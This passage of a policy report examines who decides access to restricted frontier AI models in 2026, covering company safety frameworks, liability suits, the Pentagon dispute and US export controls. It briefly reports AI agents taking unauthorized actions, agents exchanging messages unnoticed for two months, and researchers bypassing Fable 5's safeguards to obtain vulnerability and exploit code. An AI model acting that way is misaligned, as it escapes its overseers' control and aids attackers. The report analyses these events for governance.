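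Chinese open-weight models are available immediately, and ORF Middle East judges them good enough for most business tasks at a fraction of the price of American models. Singapore's national programme builds on Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba. Nobody can withdraw a model that a country has already downloaded, which is a big part of their appeal. The White House has left open models out of its access framework, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), so its limits on American models may push foreign customers towards Chinese ones.

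Chinese companies could still stop publishing the weights of new models, or Beijing could forbid them to. Countries that have downloaded Qwen can keep it, but they can't be sure of getting its successors. Open weights therefore give a country time to find another supplier, but not permanent independence.

### Choosing between countries

Anyone who offers a restricted model abroad has to decide which countries to trust. Suppose an allied government that has begun jailing journalists asks for Mythos to protect its power grid. Refusing leaves hospitals and homes exposed to attack. But if the government gets the model, its security service could use it to break into dissidents' phones. The developer could give access only to the grid operator, though the government might force the operator to share it.

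A ranking of democracies would help decide which countries should have access in clear cases, but experts often disagree about a country while its institutions are weakening. Waiting for them to agree could mean acting too late, and a country that lost access would still know about the software flaws it had already found. A scanning service that returns repairs without letting the customer prompt the model would be safer. It would still carry some risk because countries use some of the same software, so a list of flaws in one country's systems could help someone attack another's.

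This overlap is an even bigger problem when two states are in dispute. Giving one of them access means taking its side, giving both access helps each attack the other, and giving neither access favours whichever already has better hackers. The least bad choice may be to repair the software that both use and publish the updates, without giving either government the model. That would not fix systems that only one of them uses, including many military ones.

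A simple rule, such as admitting only "credible defenders", still requires political judgement. An American company may think first of the firms whose software Americans use. A citizen of a small country might consider their own national cybersecurity agency a more credible defender than any of those firms.

### The holders of unreleased models

Restricting customers' access doesn't stop the developer from using an unreleased model for its own research, products and strategy. It doesn't restrict a government that gets early access either. The US executive order provides for a preview of up to 30 days, and RUSI asks whether a cyber review needs that long and whether officials may use the model for anything else during that time.

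METR's trend gives a rough idea of the size of these leads. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, a model 30 days ahead of its rivals has a horizon about 1.2 times as long as theirs, and a model six months ahead has one about 3.2 times as long. A longer horizon doesn't translate directly into power, but a developer that kept its best model in-house for half a year would probably gain far more than a government with a month's preview.

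The gap could also become permanent. Leicht's *Cut Off* describes a form of staged release in which the public gets a model only when it is no longer the best. Each release would then seem to widen access, but the developer and its chosen partners would always have a better model.

Davidson and colleagues propose rules against misuse inside AI companies, audits for secret loyalties, and sharing the most capable systems with several stakeholders. They also want governments to buy critical AI from more than one provider. Unlike customer vetting, these measures directly address those who hold the models. However, each additional holder is another place from which a model could leak.

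### Remedies for unequal access

RUSI recommends publishing the criteria for reviewing a model and for naming a trusted partner, though some details could stay secret. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* suggests combining classified tests with a public screen, based on computing power or capability, so that developers know whether the government will review their models. But a published criterion can still be unfair. Anthropic's figure for most Glasswing partners is more than 100 million people at risk from a major attack. If that became a formal requirement, the water company of a country with five million people would almost certainly fail it, however much those people depended on the company. A better criterion would also consider the share of a population at risk.

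Another option is to reserve places for public-interest users, such as hospitals, universities and volunteers who maintain open-source software. This would help people who have a good use for a model but little commercial influence. Many of them would need money and technical help to meet the security requirements, and without that support their places could go unused. Konwinski proposes a commons for researchers, with public and private funding, its own computing power and access to the best models. He admits that it could not match the largest companies' budgets, but it could let scientists pursue questions that those companies ignore.

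In late September the White House asked developers to stop giving new models to Britain's AI Security Institute before release, arguing that the US should check American systems first. Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026) cites a Politico report that the companies did not object and that Anthropic limited the institute's access to Mythos 5.1. By 11 October the administration had reversed its decision, according to a Telegraph report summarised in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

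Britain is one of America's closest allies and probably has the world's most experienced government testers, yet it could lose early access at Washington's request. The quick reversal shows that informal sharing can recover, but not that an ally can rely on it. Two days later, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) still listed sharing with foreign governments among the matters that the unpublished US framework left unclear. A treaty with notice periods and a right of appeal would be more dependable, but it would not help countries outside the alliance. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) raises the possibility of an international body modelled on the IAEA, the nuclear watchdog, but argues that current rivalries favour an arms race instead.

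Expiry dates would stop a temporary advantage from lasting indefinitely, but they would not give outsiders equal access. If every restriction on a Mythos model had ended after four months, outsiders would always have been at least one model behind. The limits on Mythos Preview, announced in April, would have ended in August, when selected customers already had Mythos 5. The limits on Mythos 5 would have ended in October, a month after Mythos 5.1 appeared. Outsiders would still have known the longest they would have to wait, and a small firm or a foreign hospital could have planned around it.

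## Should companies set the criteria?

In 2026 developers usually decided first who could use a new model, and governments reacted. Whether developers should keep that role depends partly on how they decide, because a company that lets others challenge its decisions deserves more trust than one whose chief executive can decide alone.

### Who decides inside a developer

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's own specialists assess the catastrophic risks of its models and write a Risk Report every three to six months. They publish an extra analysis when Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model. Colleagues look for weaknesses in a draft report, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders to comment. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether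 development or release can go ahead.

They report their decision afterwards to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. The board and the trust have to approve a Risk Report only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, for example the argument that rivals' models create much of the danger anyway.

Anthropic employees can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously, and at least 200 of them see each Risk Report in full, though none of them has a veto. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether the company followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were right.

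Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders approves descriptions of how a model could cause severe harm and recommends safeguards. OpenAI's top leadership can accept or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees their decisions. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework calls for a safety review when a model reaches certain thresholds. The February 2025 version left approval of the company's response to internal councils.

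These procedures deal much more with whether a model's safeguards are good enough than with who should get the model. Anthropic's policy did not govern the choice of partners for Mythos Preview, so its rules on review and objection did not apply.

The companies also choose which harms count. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with Californian and European law. It covers risks of a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A cyberattack on hospitals that killed 60 people would count under the second definition but not the first. OpenAI set a much higher threshold for harm in its own framework than in the one it wrote for regulators, though it says its safeguards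 also address many smaller harms.

### Rules that a company can rewrite

Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy since September 2023, and five of them took effect between February and July 2026. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust, with no need for an outsider to agree. Anthropic must publish each new version with a list of changes, but can do so on the day it takes effect.

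Some of Anthropic's changes made its rules easier to comply with. In 2024 it acknowledged that it had completed a set of tests three days after its three-month deadline (Anthropic, 2026). It extended the interval to six months, arguing that this would prevent rushed work. In May 2025 it stopped requiring one of its security standards to protect against sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it applied that standard to. Anthropic said the main danger came from many people getting around the safeguards, not from an employee stealing the model. This may be correct, but a company invites suspicion when it relaxes a standard just before having to meet it.

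The February 2026 rewrite went further by separating what Anthropic plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Earlier versions committed the company to reducing the risk from its models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. Anthropic now says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations on its own. It argues that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

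Anthropic still promises to delay a model that could automate AI research, but only in certain circumstances, such as when the company has a clear lead or when every relevant competitor has strong safety measures. Anthropic itself judges whether either is true. Neither seems likely to apply often, since Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Other changes tightened the policy. Since April 2026 the trust has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report, and it must approve the reviewers. Anthropic must also commission a review if it both judges that a model has crossed its threshold for automated research and removes important information from the public report.

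In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI, which researches AI governance, says it would rather a company be honest about these limits than make promises it won't keep. GovAI welcomes the new reports but notes that they still rely largely on Anthropic's own account. It also worries that other developers will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their commitments.

In April 2025, OpenAI made its release rules depend on competitors. Until then, it had said it would not release a model that presented more than a "medium" risk. Fortune (2025) reported that under the new rules it would consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. If several companies adopt rules like this, the least cautious can loosen the limits for all of them. Once it released a risky model, the others could truthfully say that releasing similar ones added little risk.

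### The case for company control

A developer has its model before anyone else and knows how it was built. The developer can test the model during training, compare versions and change the safeguards without waiting for a new regulation. Only the host can switch off a hosted model, so the US government had to direct Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. Any outside body that set the criteria would still depend on the developer to apply them.

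Developers have also acted without being ordered to. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July, and that OpenAI had also paused some training. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), Anthropic moved whole teams to other work, and each team had to meet security conditions before returning to its previous work.

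In November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no security incident prompted the delay. Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve future models. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

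These decisions are evidence that a company can put safety ahead of speed. They also support the argument that a developer won't restrict a model lightly, because doing so loses it sales. A regulator loses no revenue by refusing access, so it might restrict too much. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive says the company has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission, and that its example encourages competitors to improve.

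But even the company closest to a model can fail to notice what the model is doing. OpenAI's agents exchanged messages for about two months before the company understood their significance. No rule required Anthropic's six-week delay, so another chief executive, or the same one under more pressure from shareholders, could decide differently next time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when that goes against its own interests and sometimes doesn't, and that its race to be the safest company also encourages others to race towards more powerful AI.

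### Judging one's own product

A developer that sets the criteria also decides whether its own product meets them. It has invested heavily in the model, knows when its rivals are likely to release theirs, and employs the people who run many of the tests. This can affect the result even if those people are honest. When test results are ambiguous, as they were in the biology trials for Mythos 5, someone has to decide how much doubt is acceptable. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes such a decision as a "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". OpenAI says it has sometimes treated a threshold as crossed because it couldn't rule that out. A less careful company could use the same flexibility to reach whatever conclusion it preferred.

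A developer may also compete with the organisations it excludes. Anthropic sells a service that uses Mythos 5 to look for flaws in customers' software, and it also decides which security firms can use the model themselves. A firm it turned down could lose clients to Anthropic's service. Nothing suggests that Anthropic has rejected anyone to limit competition, but a rejected firm would have no way to find out. In most other industries, a company that controlled something its competitors needed would face questions from antitrust authorities.

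The people who bear the consequences of a company's criteria have little say in them. Shareholders can replace a board and customers can leave, but a hospital harmed by a misused model might be neither a shareholder nor a customer. A foreign government that couldn't protect its power grid because it was denied access to a model couldn't replace the company's board either. Anthropic's trust is meant to represent interests other than profit, but the public doesn't choose its members.

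### Are restricted releases marketing?

Calling a model too dangerous to sell also advertises how capable it is. Amodei acknowledges in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that Anthropic's warnings have led to accusations of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture. When Anthropic suggested a global pause in June, some critics called it cover for the company's upcoming stock-market listing, according to The Executive Brief. The Internet Governance Project (2026) was more troubled by the growing links between the leading developers and US security agencies. Two days before Anthropic's proposal, the executive order had set up a system that let the government see covered models first.

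There is some evidence for the charge that companies restrict models for publicity. Organisations lobbied for access to Mythos Preview, and a waiting list of banks and governments is good advertising. Anthropic's lost sales were limited, because it released a Mythos-class model to the public about two months later. Small models could also find some of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased, at least when researchers pointed them to the right code. OpenAI announced its own restricted cyber model a week after Anthropic did. It had a real reason to vet customers, because that model refused fewer requests, but the timing suggests that it also didn't want to seem to be falling behind.

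The evidence that Mythos Preview was unusually dangerous is much stronger. The UK's AI Security Institute, which gained nothing from Anthropic's sales, confirmed the model's hacking ability in its own tests, so Anthropic had not simply invented the danger.

Amodei's later announcement of the six-week delay doesn't fit the charge about the listing very well, because Anthropic's shares had already begun trading. But a listed company still benefits from a reputation for care, and outsiders can't easily tell how soon the model would otherwise have been ready.

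A company can restrict a model both because it is dangerous and because the danger attracts publicity. The risk for the public is that the company gains publicity by announcing the restriction and sales by ending it early, and neither incentive encourages it to keep the restriction for exactly as long as the danger lasts.

### How the companies' frameworks scored

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI published the most detailed comparison of what developers had promised. They scored 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria and supported the scores with quotations and reasons. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

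The scores are low partly because the standard is demanding, since industries such as aviation have had decades to develop their rules. Stelling and colleagues therefore also scored a hypothetical company that adopted the best practices already found among the 12. It got 54%, three times the median.

| Area | Median company | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
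| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

The gap is widest in governance, which includes who decides and who checks the decision. Lack of scientific knowledge is also the weakest excuse here, because companies in other industries have appointed risk officers and auditors for decades. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero, and seven companies scored zero for internal audit. It was often unclear who made the final decision or who could veto it. Many important promises were almost impossible to break because they used phrases such as "may consider".

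Stelling and colleagues scored companies' written frameworks rather than their conduct. A company could behave better than its framework requires, as Anthropic did when it delayed training, or fail to do what it promised. The scores also measure whether a commitment is present rather than how well it would work, and another team might weigh the criteria differently. Anthropic has rewritten its policy since the scoring, in 2026, so its 34% doesn't describe the current version.

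### Responsible access policies

*AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions* (Kembery and Reed, 2024) found that developers' decisions about access were often ad hoc and opaque, with little evidence behind them. For example, OpenAI's framework at the time mentioned limiting dangerous models to trusted parties but didn't define "trusted party". The paper also warned that a company might prefer looser access because it brings in more paying customers, even if it gives criminals more help.

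One proposal is for each company to publish a "responsible access policy" and fill in a grid, with types of access along one side and groups of users along the other. The same model might be safe for the public to use in a chat window but too dangerous for them to retrain, while a government laboratory could safely do both. A company would test what each group could do with each type of access, and commit in advance to conditions for granting or withdrawing it.

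By late 2026 developers had adopted parts of this.

| What Kembery and Reed proposed | What developers had done by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Test capabilities under each type of access | Partly adopted: Anthropic compared the help people could get from Fable 5's public safeguards with what Opus 4.8 offered |
| Assess the risk from each group of users | Partly adopted: Anthropic and OpenAI sort applicants into tiers, with published requirements or factors |
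| Commit in advance to when access will widen or end | Mostly missing: Anthropic set no pass mark or end date for the limits on Mythos Preview |

Anthropic's criteria gradually became more specific. In October 2024 it planned to judge partners by their trustworthiness and by how beneficial their intended use was. Two years later its Cyber Verification Program listed the documents that a small testing firm must supply. The list is a considerable improvement for applicants, who can now see how to qualify for a restricted model, but it doesn't cover what would make Anthropic restrict the next one.

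The missing commitments are also the hardest to write, because a test chosen a year ahead may soon be too easy to distinguish dangerous models from others. Kembery and Reed partly anticipated this problem by asking companies to keep reviewing their decisions. Even without predicting the right test score, a company could at least promise a procedure, such as publishing its reasons for a restriction within a month and reconsidering it at set intervals.

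### Liability and the November lawsuits

Even if a developer sets its own criteria, a court can make it pay when they prove inadequate. Whether this encourages enough caution depends on how much of the damage the company expects to pay for. A company interested only in profit would choose general release over vetted access when

$$G > q\,p\,\min(D, W)$$

Here $G$ is the extra profit from general release, $p$ is the chance that it leads to a disaster, $D$ is the damage, $W$ is the most the company could pay, and $q$ is the chance that a court makes it pay.

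Suppose general release would earn a company an extra $200 million but has a 1% chance of causing $50 billion of damage. The expected damage is $500 million, so a company that was certain to pay for all the damage would keep the model restricted. If victims could prove negligence in only a quarter of such cases, the company would expect to pay $125 million and would release the model. Liability also deters companies less from risking the largest disasters. A 0.01% chance of $5 trillion of damage has the same expected cost, but a company worth $1 trillion could pay for at most a fifth of the damage.

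Amodei argues that new regulation should not weaken liability, and that complying with regulation should not protect a company that failed to take reasonable care. He also thinks liability alone is not enough. Mowshowitz, who quotes and often criticises him, agrees on both points.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the attack on Hugging Face, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*). OpenAI never offered customers the most capable model involved in the attack, so the case is about how a developer treats its own unreleased models. A ruling against OpenAI could make every developer more careful with internal tests, but it would come long after the harm and might do little to settle who should have access to a finished product.

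California can also fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own published framework. Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is unclear. The penalty is far smaller than the sums in the example, and it gives companies a reason to make vague promises.

The other suit goes much further, seeking to block further development of the most advanced models. Public Citizen and other nonprofits filed it in San Francisco on 12 November against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that the nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

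If courts accept such warnings as evidence, companies will have less reason to call their models dangerous for publicity. But executives might also stop disclosing dangers the public needs to know about. A judge would also have to decide which models are too advanced, using the same uncertain tests as the developers. An order against five American companies would not stop developers in China, though the nonprofits could reply that this does not excuse a business practice that is unlawful in California.

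### When the customer is the state

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic tests whether a developer can set terms for a customer far more powerful than itself. In July 2025 Anthropic won a defence contract, and Claude became the first frontier model authorised for the US government's classified networks, according to an analysis from Fudan University. Anthropic's two red lines barred anyone from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons.

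The government refused to accept any restrictions. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut a supplier out of military work. The designation has two versions, which rest on different laws. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other, two to one. Anthropic sought a rehearing on 13 October, according to *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (The Next Web, 2026). The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026).

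The best argument for the government is that voters elect it, not Anthropic, to defend the country. A company that makes aircraft doesn't choose the air force's targets, and an army can't safely rely on software whose supplier might object in the middle of a war. In Anthropic's favor, a company is normally free to decline a contract, and a limit on mass surveillance protects the same voters who elect the government. If officials can punish a developer for insisting on such a limit, other developers may never ask for one.

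The appeals court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. But restricted access depends on that ability, and a developer can't enforce any terms if the government insists on removing it. The Pentagon doesn't need every company to accept its argument, since it can buy from a competitor that sets no such terms.

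## How did the US government come to control access in 2026?

The Pentagon had objected to Anthropic's terms as a customer of the company. In June 2026, other parts of the US government began to influence who else could use the strongest American models. Official documents and company statements establish much of what happened, but some of the most serious claims come from unnamed sources.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Main evidence |
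|---|---|---|
| 2 June | Trump signs Executive Order 14409 | Published order |
| 12 June | Commerce Department bars foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Anthropic's statement, confirmed by a US official |
| 26 June | Mythos 5 returns for some US organisations, and OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 at the government's request | Company statements |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts its controls on both Anthropic models | Letter from the commerce secretary |
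| 9 July | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to the public | The release itself; a news report says officials cleared it the day before |
| 14 July | White House announces Gold Eagle | Official announcement |
| 17 July | CNBC reports that the White House is taking over decisions about access | Unnamed sources, denied by an official |
| 4 August | Officials brief companies on a finished framework that they don't plan to publish | News reports and an official's statement |

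### The order of 2 June

President Donald Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) after Anthropic's warning about Mythos made officials increasingly concerned, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). The order describes advanced AI as a source of national strength that also raises new security problems. It rejects "overly burdensome regulation" and calls for close work with industry to quickly deploy the best and most secure technology.

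The administration also wanted more defenders to have good tools, so the order told agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity services, including covered frontier models where appropriate. Organisations like these would probably struggle to get into a developer's own programme.

The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are covered, after consulting officials such as the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser. The decision depends on a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities, so a model that was dangerous only in biology would not be covered. Developers can ask whether a model is covered, give the government access to it, and work with officials to choose the trusted partners.

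Under the order, the government's preview can last up to 30 days before a model's release to trusted partners. News reports often describe the 30 days as coming before the public release instead. If a developer planned to give a model to its partners on 1 September, the government could have it from 2 August. The public might wait much longer, because the order doesn't limit how long a model can be available only to partners.

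A draft from May would have allowed a preview of up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). On METR's recent trend, the longest time horizon grows about 1.8-fold in 90 days and about 1.2-fold in 30. Shortening the preview to 30 days therefore greatly reduced the head start officials could get.

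The order says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model. But this clause covers only that section, and another preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws. Ten days later the Commerce Department used one of those powers.

The law firm Ropes & Gray noted in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) that the order was voluntary in form but set up substantial institutions, including the classified benchmark and the review period. By contrast, the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that a voluntary system could leave gaps if major developers declined to take part or the review was too short to find the risks. It also warns that collecting sensitive model details in federal systems could attract attackers.

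### The directive of 12 June

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21pm Eastern time on 12 June, three days after the release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) had set his computer to send Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. The model answered at 9:58pm and was unavailable a minute later.

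The department used export controls, which let it require a licence before a company sends certain goods or technology abroad. These controls can also cover "deemed exports", in which someone gives controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States. The directive could therefore apply to a French engineer at Anthropic's offices. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls this the first known US use of export controls of this kind.

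Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone, although the directive did not require it to cut off Americans. The directive took effect immediately, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Asking for photo ID would not have solved the problem quickly, since an American driving licence usually doesn't show whether its holder is a citizen.

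A ban on foreign nationals was also a poor match for the danger. If someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, an American criminal could have used it as easily as a foreign one, while a British hospital was no threat. The department seems to have used export controls because they were available and fast.

### The disputed flaw

Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company later explained that the government had learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's main backers. The researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

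The government has published little about its reasoning, but there is a reasonable case for acting. Only Fable 5's safeguards kept Mythos 5's hacking ability from the public, and officials who heard of a way past them couldn't immediately know how much else it would unlock. The investor David Sacks, who had recently left his post as Trump's AI adviser, called the release reckless the next day, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump administration reignites its feud with Anthropic over latest AI models* (2026). AsiaOne quotes him as saying that Amodei came to Washington in April and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon". After such a warning, officials had some reason to be cautious when the safeguards appeared to fail.

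The public evidence about this flaw, however, favours Anthropic. The company tested other models on the same tasks and found that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models that it asked to demonstrate the exploit could write the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small models. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but most of these models were public, so officials who had the report could have repeated the tests.

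Outside experts were sceptical too. Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research, told reporters that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" saw a factual basis for the action. AsiaOne reports that a broad group of technology experts also criticised it. Anthropic says that researchers at the Commerce Department's CAISI tested the safeguards from before and after the incident and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The department has published no account showing whether it consulted those researchers before sending the letter.

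Anthropic argued that if a narrow bypass were enough to recall a model, no company could release one, because every safeguard in the industry has such weaknesses. It is now drafting a standard for judging them with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. They propose to score a bypass on four questions:

- How much does it add to what people can do with existing tools?
- How many kinds of attack does it help with?
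- How much work does it take to turn it into an attack?
- How easily can others find it?

The Amazon case shows why a regulator would need all four. Anthropic described the method as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Its overall severity was probably low because it added almost nothing to what other models could already do, even though it would be easy to use and not very hard to think of. A regulator might still want a different standard, since Anthropic began drafting this one just after it lost two products over a report about a bypass.

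### How the models came back

Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's method more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming, even though the weakness it addressed hadn't exposed any special hacking ability, according to Anthropic.

On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5's return for a set of American organisations, which Quartz (2026) put at about 100. On 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that a licence was "no longer required" for Mythos 5 or Fable 5, in a letter quoted by Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, while Anthropic was still working with officials to restore access for its other Mythos partners.

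The model with fewer safeguards therefore returned before the one with more. That order makes sense if the government trusted a short list of vetted organisations more than it trusted filters, but less sense if it was mainly worried about the model's capabilities, because every Mythos user had fewer limits to get around.

According to Bove (2026), Lutnick said officials had spent the two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* reports that the department lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. Anthropic says these include earlier government access to major new models and their safeguards, fast warnings about serious bypasses, and staff and computing power for joint research. Some of this continued earlier work, and much of it would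 help officials judge the next model, but the commitments went far beyond fixing the flaw in the Amazon report.

### OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6

On 26 June, the day Mythos 5 began to return, OpenAI announced its GPT-5.6 models. Its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the company had shown the government its plans and, "at their request", was starting with a small group of trusted partners. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch.

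AsiaOne reports that roughly 20 customers had access and that the administration had approved them. OpenAI said only that it had told the government which partners were participating, which doesn't establish that it needed permission to add them.

OpenAI said Sol, the strongest of the models, did not reach the "Critical" cyber threshold in its Preparedness Framework. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some components of an attack, but did not produce a complete working attack on its own. The model was therefore fit for general release with safeguards under the company's published standard.

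The government still had reason to be concerned. OpenAI found that Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on one exploit benchmark while writing about a third as much text. In April, Anthropic had considered that level of ability too dangerous for general release. If officials had let OpenAI release a comparable model to everyone right after Fable 5 was withdrawn, Anthropic could fairly have complained of unequal treatment. OpenAI's safeguards might have justified treating the companies differently, but officials would have needed time to test them.

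OpenAI gave two reasons for the limited release. The government had requested it, and OpenAI said it had also chosen stronger safeguards and a phased release because Sol was a large improvement and tests can't cover every way people might use a model. It said this kind of process should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from defenders and other users. OpenAI had agreed because it thought this was the fastest way to a broad release while officials worked out a repeatable process.

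The limit on GPT-5.6 lasted 13 days. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* cites an Axios report of 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light". The model went on general release the next day (Forlini, 2026, *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*).

### Gold Eagle and the question of who chose the customers

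On 14 July the White House (2026) announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. It collects reports of flaws from different industries, checks them and decides which are most urgent. Defence secretary Pete Hegseth called it a "wartime footing". Officials said it would cut duplicate scanning and help defenders repair flaws before attackers could exploit them. That aim fits the evidence from Mythos Preview, which found flaws much faster than people could check and repair them.

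Three days later, CNBC reported that Gold Eagle would also decide which organisations got access to new models. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) says CNBC cited two people familiar with the matter. According to Quartz, Anthropic and OpenAI would need the US government's approval before bringing partners into a launch.

A White House official denied this, telling reporters that the administration does not approve private companies' releases and that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies".

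The documents don't support the claim about Gold Eagle itself. The White House announcement describes work on vulnerabilities and doesn't mention approving customers. The law firm K&L Gates, in *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026), explains that the clearinghouse and the process for new models come from different sections of the June order, and that Gold Eagle doesn't change that process. CNBC's sources may have been describing plans that officials had not announced, or may have confused the two programmes. Quartz's account also calls for caution because it described Fable 5 as still restricted almost three weeks after the model had returned.

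But the broader claim that officials had a say in who got access is well supported. The order provides for the government to help select trusted partners, and OpenAI limited its launch at officials' request. The denial is accurate if it means that OpenAI could legally have refused. It isn't accurate for Fable 5, because a binding directive had decided who could use that model.

### The framework nobody outside can read

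The order gave officials until 1 August to design the voluntary framework. A White House official said they had met the deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). People familiar with the plans told Semafor that the leading developers had not seen the details before a briefing on 4 August (*White House silent on public release of its AI framework*). Those present, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026).

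Outsiders know the framework's contents only from news reports. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes high-security storage, detailed access logs and limits on which government employees can use a model during the 30 days. These are sensible precautions against a leak. Several offices would take part in the review. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*, report that the framework would leave out cheaper open models.

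The reports don't include the most important terms, and smaller developers don't know the threshold for a covered model. The order allows a small company to ask the government about its own model, but the company would have to decide whether to join a scheme without having read the rules.

The list of trusted partners is just as unclear. The Information reports confusion over who belongs to the programme. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) adds that it was not clear whether any foreign government would qualify. A bank that wasn't on the list in August could not tell whether officials had rejected it, had not yet considered it, or expected a developer to nominate it.

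There are good reasons to keep part of the system secret. A published benchmark could show attackers which skills the government fears most. Developers could also train their models to score just below the threshold, a problem the AI entrepreneur Siméon Campos raised in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). Naming the partners could tell thieves where to look for a restricted model. These reasons don't justify withholding the procedure, the time limits or the general requirements for becoming a partner.

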